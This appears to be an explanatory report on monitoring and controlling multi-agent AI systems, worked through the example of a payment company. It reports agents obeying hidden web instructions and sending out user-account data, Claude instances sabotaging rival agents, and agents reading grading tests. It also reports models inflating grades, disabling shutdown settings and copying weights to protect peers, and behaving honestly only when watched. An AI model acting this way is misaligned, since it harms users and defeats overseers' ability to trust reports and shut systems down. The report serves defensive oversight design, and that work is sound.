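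- **Time.** If a program starts a tenth of a second after the worker's model writes a command, the command probably caused it. This is less reliable when workers share a machine. Suppose seven other workers each make a tool call every 10 seconds on average, at random moments. The chance that at least one of them made a call in the half second before an event is 1 − e^(−0.35), or about 30%.
- **Process.** The operating system gives each running program a number and records which program started it. An auditor can follow these links from the bank request back to the worker's harness. The links fail if a test asks a database server that was already running to change a table, because the worker did not start that server.
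- **Task identifier.** The harness can attach the task's identifier to the first program it starts, and later programs inherit it. This connects system events to the trace, but a program can usually remove or change an inherited value.

Separate sandboxes make it much easier to match events to workers, because the company can give each sandbox a label that the worker inside cannot alter. Every event in that sandbox then belongs to that worker.

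### Tools that watch from outside the agent

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a tool that does this matching automatically. It uses eBPF, a feature of Linux that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The tool works in four steps:

1. It reads the agent's exchange with its model just before encryption and just after decryption.
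2. It records the programs, files and connections of the agent and of every program descended from it.
3. It links model responses to system events by process, by time (within 100 to 500 milliseconds) and by shared details such as file names.
4. A second language model reads the linked record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

In one test, an agent had to build a program whose documentation led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task. In another test, AgentSight detected an agent that kept repeating the same failing search. It also tracked a team of six coding agents and showed that some were waiting for files that others had locked. These three demonstrations show that the method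 can work, but they do not give a detection rate.

AgentSight's links fail when an effect comes hours later from an unrelated program. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each exchange with the model a label, kept in the kernel. The label passes to the programs that result from the exchange, to the files they write, and to any program that later opens those files.

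In one test, an agent scheduled a malicious script to run every hour. The computer's scheduler later ran the script, which opened a connection to the attacker, and the labels linked that connection to the original request. In a second test, one session influenced a later one without sending it a message. The first session added a harmful command to a file of standing instructions, and the later session read the file and ran the command when its user made an ordinary request.

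Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both links, but they did not compare the two tools on these attacks. Their labels could also spread too far. If every program reads a file that the test worker once wrote to, the label soon covers most of the machine. They have not yet measured how often a label is wrong or missing.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar marks for programs and ordinary files but does not try to recover the agent's purpose. In a controlled test, its tool found a chain of actions that ran through a file and was missing from the application's own trace. When a program ends, the tool also marks the program that started it. This preserves the link to short-lived helper programs but can connect programs that never exchanged data.

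AgentSpy, the tool by Bühler and colleagues, uses fixed rules instead of a second model. It runs the agent in a temporary virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and records what every program does. The researchers ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. All three runs passed every test in 88 combinations of task and model.

In 16 of those 88 cases (18%), at least one run did something unrelated to the task. Six of these, all with the same model, involved reading the tests that would grade the work. The definition of unrelated activity was broad enough to include a web search that the task had not mentioned. Still, a company that looked only at test results would have missed all of this activity.

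The researchers also planted malicious scripts in 25 runs, and the agent carried out the attack in 18 of them. AgentSpy detected 14 of these attacks and raised no alarm in the 32 runs without an attack. In the four it missed, a script added an attacker's address to the places where Git, the program that stores the code's history, can send the code. The agent never sent anything there, and the change stayed inside its permitted folder, so the change broke no rule. A comparison of the whole disk would have revealed it, but comparing versions of the code would not have, because Git keeps this setting outside the files it tracks.

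| Tool | How it links events to an agent | Slowdown | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Process, time and shared details | 0.4–4.9% | Delayed effects from unrelated programs |
| AgentLoupe | A label for each exchange with the model | 4.5–8.0% | Unknown error rate |
| Agent-Warden | Marks on programs and files | 0.2–3.5% | No record of purpose |
| AgentSpy | A separate virtual machine for each run | Not detectable in ten runs | Harm that breaks none of its rules |

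The slowdowns were measured on different machines and tasks, but they suggest that speed is not a good reason to go without such a record. Security is a bigger concern, because these tools depend on the kernel and a worker with administrator rights might be able to switch them off. The payment company should withhold those rights and protect these records in the same way as the log.

### Holding effects before they become final

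Recording a payment does not undo it, and the record may go unread for months. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had reached the open internet and compromised real systems (Fortune, 2026). The earliest of the three dated from April, and Anthropic announced the findings at the end of July. Preventing such outcomes requires a control that can hold an action before it takes effect.

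| Control | What it could hold in the payment company | Where it has to sit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | A refund above a set amount | At the hub, if only the gateway has the bank's credentials |
| Outbound network proxy | A connection to an unlisted site | At the hub or another shared point, with a rule beside each worker that blocks every other route |
| Disposable copy of the system | Changed files, installed packages and leftover programs | Beside each worker |
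| Human approval | A live payment or a permanent deletion | At the hub, if the action cannot happen without it |

A tool gateway receives tool calls and carries them out on the workers' behalf. It can easily check a refund request, because the amount and recipient have their own fields, but a call to "run the test suite" doesn't show its effects, which depend on code that hasn't run yet. Bühler and colleagues mention earlier work that lists what a tool server may access and uses software to enforce the list while the server runs. That software has to run alongside the tool.

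An outbound proxy is a program through which all connections to the internet must pass. Bühler and colleagues describe a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which agents building a spreadsheet together were told to use only local files. A fault prevented them from reading each other's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting site. A proxy with a list of permitted sites would have refused the connection. But it would not stop a worker from hiding data in a request to a permitted site, and it cannot read encrypted content unless the company lets it decrypt the traffic.

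For the test run, the company could combine a disposable copy with the other controls:

1. It starts a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the code and a substitute for the bank.
2. The worker runs the tests there, and the proxy handles every outside connection.
3. A recorder that the worker cannot change logs the system events and compares the machine before and after.
4. The router passes on the changed code and the test results, and gives the monitor the list of effects.
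5. The company deletes the virtual machine.

The last step removes the downloaded package and the leftover server. The file of wrong expected refunds would remain in the changed code, so the monitor still has to check that file. The substitute bank is essential because deleting the machine cannot undo a request it has already sent.

Blocking also limits what investigators can learn, because when a sandbox stops the first step of an attack, the later steps never happen. AgentSpy instead lets the attack finish inside its isolated machine. The payment company might examine a suspicious package this way while blocking such actions in everyday work.

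Some actions cannot be tried on a disposable copy first. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact, but the same mistake with a bank transfer could be expensive. For such actions, a person should approve the exact request the gateway will send, including the recipient and amount, rather than the worker's description of it. The company should require this only for the few actions it cannot reverse, because people can start approving requests out of habit, just as they can with dismissing false alerts.

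### Three agents and one backend

Controls attached to each worker may still miss a conflict on a machine that several workers share. In August 2026, Anthropic tested what happens when agents with incompatible tasks change the same system. Three instances of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, worked on a Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) hosted on a fourth machine. One had to convert it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript, and none initially knew about the others. Anthropic carried out 120 four-hour runs per model.

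All the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing their work and began to sabotage the other instances. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly found and stopped rival processes, and planted code disguised as another agent's. One instance of Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust program identify itself as "typescript" so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog program would leave it alone.

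How the runs ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. In other runs, all but one agent gave up. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later undid the lockout. Agents that reached a truce had not always done what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three languages. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and the other two agents eventually abandoned their assignments.

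The experiment provides little evidence about how often such conflicts occur in practice. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the researchers chose the contradictory tasks and gave the agents full control of the machine. It also argues that an orchestrator with real authority could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before work began. That is a good argument for central planning, but the orchestrator would need information about all three tasks.

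A monitor that read only messages between the agents would have found nothing during the early fighting. An agent learned about its rivals when its program stopped or its account no longer worked. Even the truces often relied on notes that agents left in files or code change descriptions. If the three agents had been workers under one orchestrator, their reports might have mentioned repeated crashes, but evidence of who caused them would have been on the fourth machine.

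The payment company therefore needs a recorder on every machine that several workers can change, as well as one beside each worker. Separate accounts would help show who made a change, but only if no worker has the administrator rights to act under another's name. The company could also require every change to a shared system to go through a gateway that accepts one change at a time and rejects any that conflict with an assignment already in progress.

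Agents can also cooperate through the effects of their actions. In an engineering project, Anthropic gave parallel agents their own copies of the code and had each one claim a task by creating a file in a shared repository. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git made the second choose another. In the August study, groups of three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs. They had no direct way to communicate, but they matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Each listing was an ordinary business action that the other sellers also used to set their prices.

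Some of this could show up in the payment company's system records. If one worker repeatedly changes a shared setting and another changes it back, a simple program can count the reversals and alert a person after the third. Cooperation is harder to detect because two workers responding to each other's files may look just like two workers doing their jobs.

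## When the orchestrator itself is wrong or untrustworthy

The payment company's monitor watches eight workers, but the orchestrator has more influence over the refund change than any of them. It decides what information each worker gets, and it writes the only account of the work that the engineer normally reads. As Reid and colleagues point out, an orchestrator's limits can become bottlenecks for the whole system, because the workers generally do not see the full task.

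### Five jobs in one agent

A language-model orchestrator may be the team's planner, messenger, summariser and judge, as well as the only source of information for the people who oversee it. In *Agents that Matter* (2026), a single lead agent plans the work, coordinates the workers, decides when they have found enough and writes the final answer. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same model plans in one mode and audits and shortens each worker's output in another. When planning, it sees only the shortened version.

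When one agent does all five jobs, its work on one can conceal a mistake in another. Suppose the payment company's orchestrator overlooks refunds requested before the merge but paid after it.

| Job | What the orchestrator does | Why the mistake stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Writes eight subtasks, none of which covers these refunds | No worker is responsible for them |
| Messenger | Leaves the security reviewer's question about them out of its next prompt to the refund-calculation worker | The worker that could fix the problem never learns of it |
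| Judge | Checks the eight reports against its own list of subtasks | The list has the same gap as the plan |
| Summariser | Writes that all eight parts are finished and all tests pass | The reviewer's question disappears |
| Source for overseers | Tells the engineer that nothing is left open | The engineer has no other account to compare |

None of this requires dishonesty, but a dishonest orchestrator could write the same summary. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that when any two agents give identical summaries, one may be a true account and the other a gloss meant to avoid further questions.

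A monitor at the hub could detect that nobody answered the reviewer's question if it compares the reviewer's original text with the orchestrator's later prompts.

### How reliable orchestrators are

Zhu and colleagues tested more than 20 models as orchestrators. Each had to direct seven workers through 679 tasks, such as data analysis and report writing, in at most 20 steps. They built the tasks backwards from known answers, which let them check intermediate steps. A task counted as completed only if every checked step was right.

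| Orchestrator | Faithfulness | Steps correct | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.2% | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.2% | 60.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 25.1% | 11.7% |
| o4-mini | 69.8% | 26.2% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.2% | 31.6% | 7.4% |

Faithfulness is calculated as the share of key words from one step's result that reappear in the orchestrator's next request. This is narrower than what it is meant to show, which is how accurately the orchestrator uses its workers' outputs. Scores ranged only from 58% to 70% across all the models, and o4-mini scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro while completing a quarter as many tasks. In the payment company's log, the orchestrator asked a worker to multiply refunds by "the function's rate" without repeating the number. That clear request might score badly, while one that copied the wrong rate of 0.92 from the previous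 report would score well. The measure also does not cover the final summary, which matters most to a human overseer.

In an earlier test of four systems with GPT-4o as orchestrator, people classified the failures by hand and attributed an average of 67.7% of them to the orchestrator. Zhu and colleagues caution that this share partly reflects the orchestrator's position in the system. An orchestrator that tries to recover from a worker's error takes on extra work and may then make the mistake that ends the run.

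The study's main theory concerns how orchestrators' choices of worker become less focused as a task goes on. It measures this with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of choosing worker i. At the first step, the models chose one worker 67.7% of the time and another 30.0%, which gives an entropy of about 1 bit. By the sixth step, their choices were almost even, with entropy close to the maximum of 2.8 bits for seven workers. Zhu and colleagues attribute the rise largely to the growing amount of text in the orchestrator's context. But some of the rise would occur even with perfect orchestrators, because different tasks need different workers later on. Their fitted curve has six adjustable parameters and the main analysis covers six steps, so a close fit is weak evidence for the theory.

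Extra reasoning made some orchestrators worse. With GPT-5, cutting the reasoning effort from high to low reduced token use by about 69% and raised the share of correct steps from 25.1% to 30.2%. The suggested cause is that long reasoning crowds out the workers' reports. If this holds for newer models, an orchestrator asked to reason at length so that a monitor has more to read may make more mistakes.

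*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what goes wrong between orchestrator and worker. The study asked four models for simple facts, such as when a book came out, under three arrangements. In the first, the model searched the web itself. In the second, it had to delegate every search to a copy of itself with a separate context. In the third, it could choose between delegating and answering from memory.

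| Arrangement | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on facts newer than the model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |

On the newer facts, orchestrators often added wrong details to their requests. One sent a worker to find the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a book. Another received the correct year for a different book but rejected it, reasoning "Subagent is wrong", because it remembered a later date. Workers also sometimes failed to pass information back. One could not open a web page and did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending it back to the same site. Telling workers to report such failures helped only a little.

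These models are also well behind today's, but the pattern should worry a company whose orchestrator directs work on code that has changed since its training. The errors leave evidence at the hub, though. A monitor that has the user's question, the orchestrator's request and the worker's answer can detect that the user asked about a book but the orchestrator asked about a film, or that the final answer contradicts the worker's.

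Content that a worker returns can also mislead an orchestrator. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which orchestrators acted on a risky worker's answer in 72.0% of cases where another worker contradicted it.

### Does hiding the orchestrator change the team?

*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) claims that an orchestrator the workers don't know about distorts the whole team in ways its output does not reveal. The study included 365 runs with five agents each, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a visible leader, some had a hidden orchestrator whose edited summaries reached the other agents as policy updates, and some had no leader. In half of the conditions, every agent also received a long set of ethical instructions.

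In the first part, an automated system in a shared house made increasingly abusive demands, ending with an order to choose someone to send out into the cold. Agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write privately. Fukui scored each team with a "dissociation index":

D = z(share of private writing) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average, and the effect sizes are differences measured in standard deviations. The table gives the main results for teams with the ethical instructions.

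| Measure | Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Dissociation index | Teams with a hidden orchestrator against teams with a visible leader | 0.98 |
| Share of private writing | Hidden orchestrators (43.7%) against their own workers (11.2%) | 3.56 |
| Share of private writing | Hidden orchestrators (43.7%) against visible leaders (21.5%) | 2.00 |
| Share of private writing | Workers under a hidden orchestrator (11.2%) against members of leaderless teams (6.1%) | 0.50 |

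In the second part, teams reviewed a software specification with three planted errors, and every team found at least one. Fukui concludes that hidden orchestration causes internal distortion that output tests cannot detect.

The measures do not support such a strong conclusion. The largest effect has a simple explanation, since Fukui's prompt told the hidden orchestrator that the other members could not directly see its statements. That gave it less reason to speak publicly, so writing privately may just have been a sensible response. Fukui also found this effect after the fact and did not set out to test it.

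The index is hard to interpret because protective words raise it, so a team that objects more strongly to the abuse scores as more dissociated. Yet the paper's title says that hidden orchestrators suppress protective behaviour, which the study also measures by counting words. With the ethical instructions, Fukui's averages for each role add up to about 141 protective words per team under a hidden orchestrator, 150 under a visible leader and 154 with no leader. Teams with hidden orchestrators also spoke about 13% fewer words in public than teams with visible leaders, which may account for much of the gap between those two groups.

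The perfect result in the second part is no better as evidence. When Fukui gave teams 60 specifications without planted errors, the same keyword scoring still registered at least one hit in every run, though far fewer overall. Because the score reached its maximum even when there were no planted errors to find, it cannot show whether the orchestrator affected the work. The two parts also used different tasks, so no run measured both the supposed distortion and the quality of the output.

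Fukui acknowledges several of these limits, including that people did not systematically check whether the keywords measure what they are meant to. The narrower finding that an orchestrator's instructions can greatly change how much it writes in private is still relevant to monitoring, because a monitor that reads only messages between agents would not receive that text. The payment company's workers know they have an orchestrator, so they more closely resemble the teams with a visible leader.

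### When one weakness affects every agent

Suppose the payment company runs its orchestrator, workers and monitor on the same model, and the model tends to treat exchange rates like amounts of money. The exchange-rate worker rounds the rate to two decimal places, the orchestrator accepts the result, and the monitor doesn't flag it. Because all three make the same mistake, they work as only one check. Reid and colleagues call this failure monoculture collapse.

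Say that two monitors each miss 10% of harmful messages. If their misses are independent, both miss the same message in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they always miss the same messages, the figure is 10% and the second monitor adds nothing. In between, with a miss rate m and a correlation r between the misses, the probability that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Harmful messages that both miss |
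|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit. The company can estimate the correlation between its two monitors by sending both the same 200 planted messages. Both monitors should miss about two of the same messages if their errors are independent, and about 20 if their errors are fully correlated.

Using a different family of models for the monitor helps, but probably less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o,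 Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These numbers do not belong in the formula above, because forecasters who face the same surprising event all err in the same direction. Still, the paper puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

The records that monitors read may matter more than the models they use. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested twelve small models that checked payments against three separate records, such as the invoice and the company's list of suppliers. A false record misled only the monitors that read it. The pattern also held for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Requiring approval from monitors that read at least two different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer. In a worst-case test, no rule based on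 the twelve models alone could be both safe and usable, but adding an ordinary program that compares the fields solved the problem for the attacks measured.

A monitor from another vendor therefore gives the payment company little protection if it reads only the orchestrator's summary. One monitor could instead read the workers' original reports, and another could read the system records of what their tools did, while a program checks the refund amounts. This works best for facts the company can look up. Separate records are harder to find for a question such as whether the new code is well designed.

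#### Judging one's own work

An orchestrator also judges results that depend on its own plan and prompts, which are still in its context. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked ten models to rate actions such as code changes (*Self-Attribution Bias*, 2026). The models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier output than when a user presented it in a fresh context. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve unsafe code.

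Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. Similarly, *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the names on security plans and found that four models, on average, did not favour plans carrying their own name. The bias seems to come from where the text appears in the conversation. The company could reduce it cheaply by having a fresh copy of the model judge the work, although that copy would share the original's blind spots. Khullar and colleagues tested models on their own actions, so the bias may be weaker when an orchestrator judges code that a worker wrote.

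### Models that protect other models

An orchestrator may also shield a worker on purpose. Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that models sometimes resist the shutdown of other agents. According to *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, one agent had to grade another, knowing that a low score would get the other agent shut down, or manage files on a server that held the other agent's weights. Some models inflated the grade, switched off the shutdown setting or copied the weights to another server. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some graded honestly only when they believed people were watching. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that nothing in the prompt mentioned protecting the other agent.

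The replication covered five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but the size of the effect was less consistent. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The models protected another agent more when the files described a history of good cooperation, which is a concern for a company whose orchestrator keeps notes on workers it has used for months.

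The four models tested protected a human employee who would lose their job about as much as they protected another agent, so loyalty among AI systems does not seem to be the explanation. A grader that spares a colleague out of something like kindness still gives a false grade, so an overseer who relies on the report has the same problem whatever the motive.

The scenarios made the consequence of a bad grade obvious, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. Some models openly refused the task, so the overseer would at least know that something was wrong. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its chain of thought acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. A monitor would have needed to read this reasoning, and not only the finished grade, to get strong evidence of the misbehavior.

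If the payment company wants to know which worker to replace, it can count failed tests and reversed changes in the log. It should not rely on the orchestrator's assessment alone.

### Separating the jobs

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes a design in which no component both proposes a change and applies it, or both judges and acts. A single faulty component then cannot push a bad change through alone. The payment company could divide the work in a similar way:

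| Part | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Plan, write assignments, combine results | Deliver messages, edit the log, approve its own merge |
| Router | Store and deliver messages | Rewrite them |
| Monitor | Read the originals, hold messages, alert staff | Assign work or change code |
| Stop service | Cut off any agent's access to its model and tools | Depend on the orchestrator to pass on the order |

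If the router logs each report before delivering it, as suggested earlier, the reviewer's question about old refunds stays on record even if the summary leaves it out. That helps only if someone compares the log with the summary. The company could test this by having a worker report an invented problem and checking whether the engineer hears of it.

The monitor should receive the original messages from the router and send its alerts straight to staff. Otherwise the orchestrator could leave out an alert just as it left out the reviewer's question. The monitor can also judge better from what agents did than from the plan. In *MAS-Loop* (2026), a small model trained to choose between team designs did worse than large models when it had only the design, but matched or beat one of them when both could read a record of the run. Reading the record took roughly four times as many extra tokens.

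Choosing a monitor from a different model family than the orchestrator makes it less likely that the monitor shares the orchestrator's blind spots or sides with a copy of itself. Anderson recommends this and notes that it is still unusual, although the monitor is usually a different model. The drawbacks are that a second vendor gets access to customer data and the monitor may be less capable.

A shutdown should not depend on the orchestrator, which may be confused, busy or protective of a worker. The stop command should go to the gateway for model requests and to the systems that issue credentials, and it should work on the orchestrator too. OpenAI's Control Room follows this principle, though it can take up to 35 seconds to act. Stopping the orchestrator alone may not be enough, since agents in the Hugging Face incident continued under other coordinators after the first one.

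This arrangement gives the monitor more power, so the company also has to watch the monitor. A monitor that wrongly holds messages can halt the work, but it cannot rewrite the refund code. That limit is the main reason to keep judging separate from acting.

#### The case for keeping the jobs together

Developers have good reasons to combine these jobs. The orchestrator knows why it divided the work the way it did, which decisions it has made and which report answers which question. Separating the jobs adds handoffs where this knowledge can get lost, as the results of Stojanovska and colleagues show. A judge that hasn't seen the plan may reject a sensible compromise, or send a worker back to add something the engineer had agreed to leave out.

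Separate judges also take time and money. *VReAct* (2026) estimates that a judge makes one or two model calls per subtask while the worker makes seven to thirteen. That adds 8% to 29% to the number of calls, and a larger percentage to the cost if the judge is a stronger model. The judge also delays the work unless it runs in parallel. *VReAct* suggests using a judge mainly during development and writing a fixed check for each mistake it repeatedly catches, since fixed checks are faster and cheaper to run.

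Splitting up the planner can have benefits besides safety. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) separates dividing a task from choosing workers, so developers can change the pool of workers without retraining the planner. But this design doesn't specify who checks the result.

The payment company can let the orchestrator keep planning and judging reports for its own purposes, such as deciding whether to send a worker back. Moving delivery and storage to a router leaves the orchestrator's context intact and adds little delay. The company could require a separate judge before every merge that affects the connection to the bank, but a separate judge is harder to justify for the wording of the customer's refund page.
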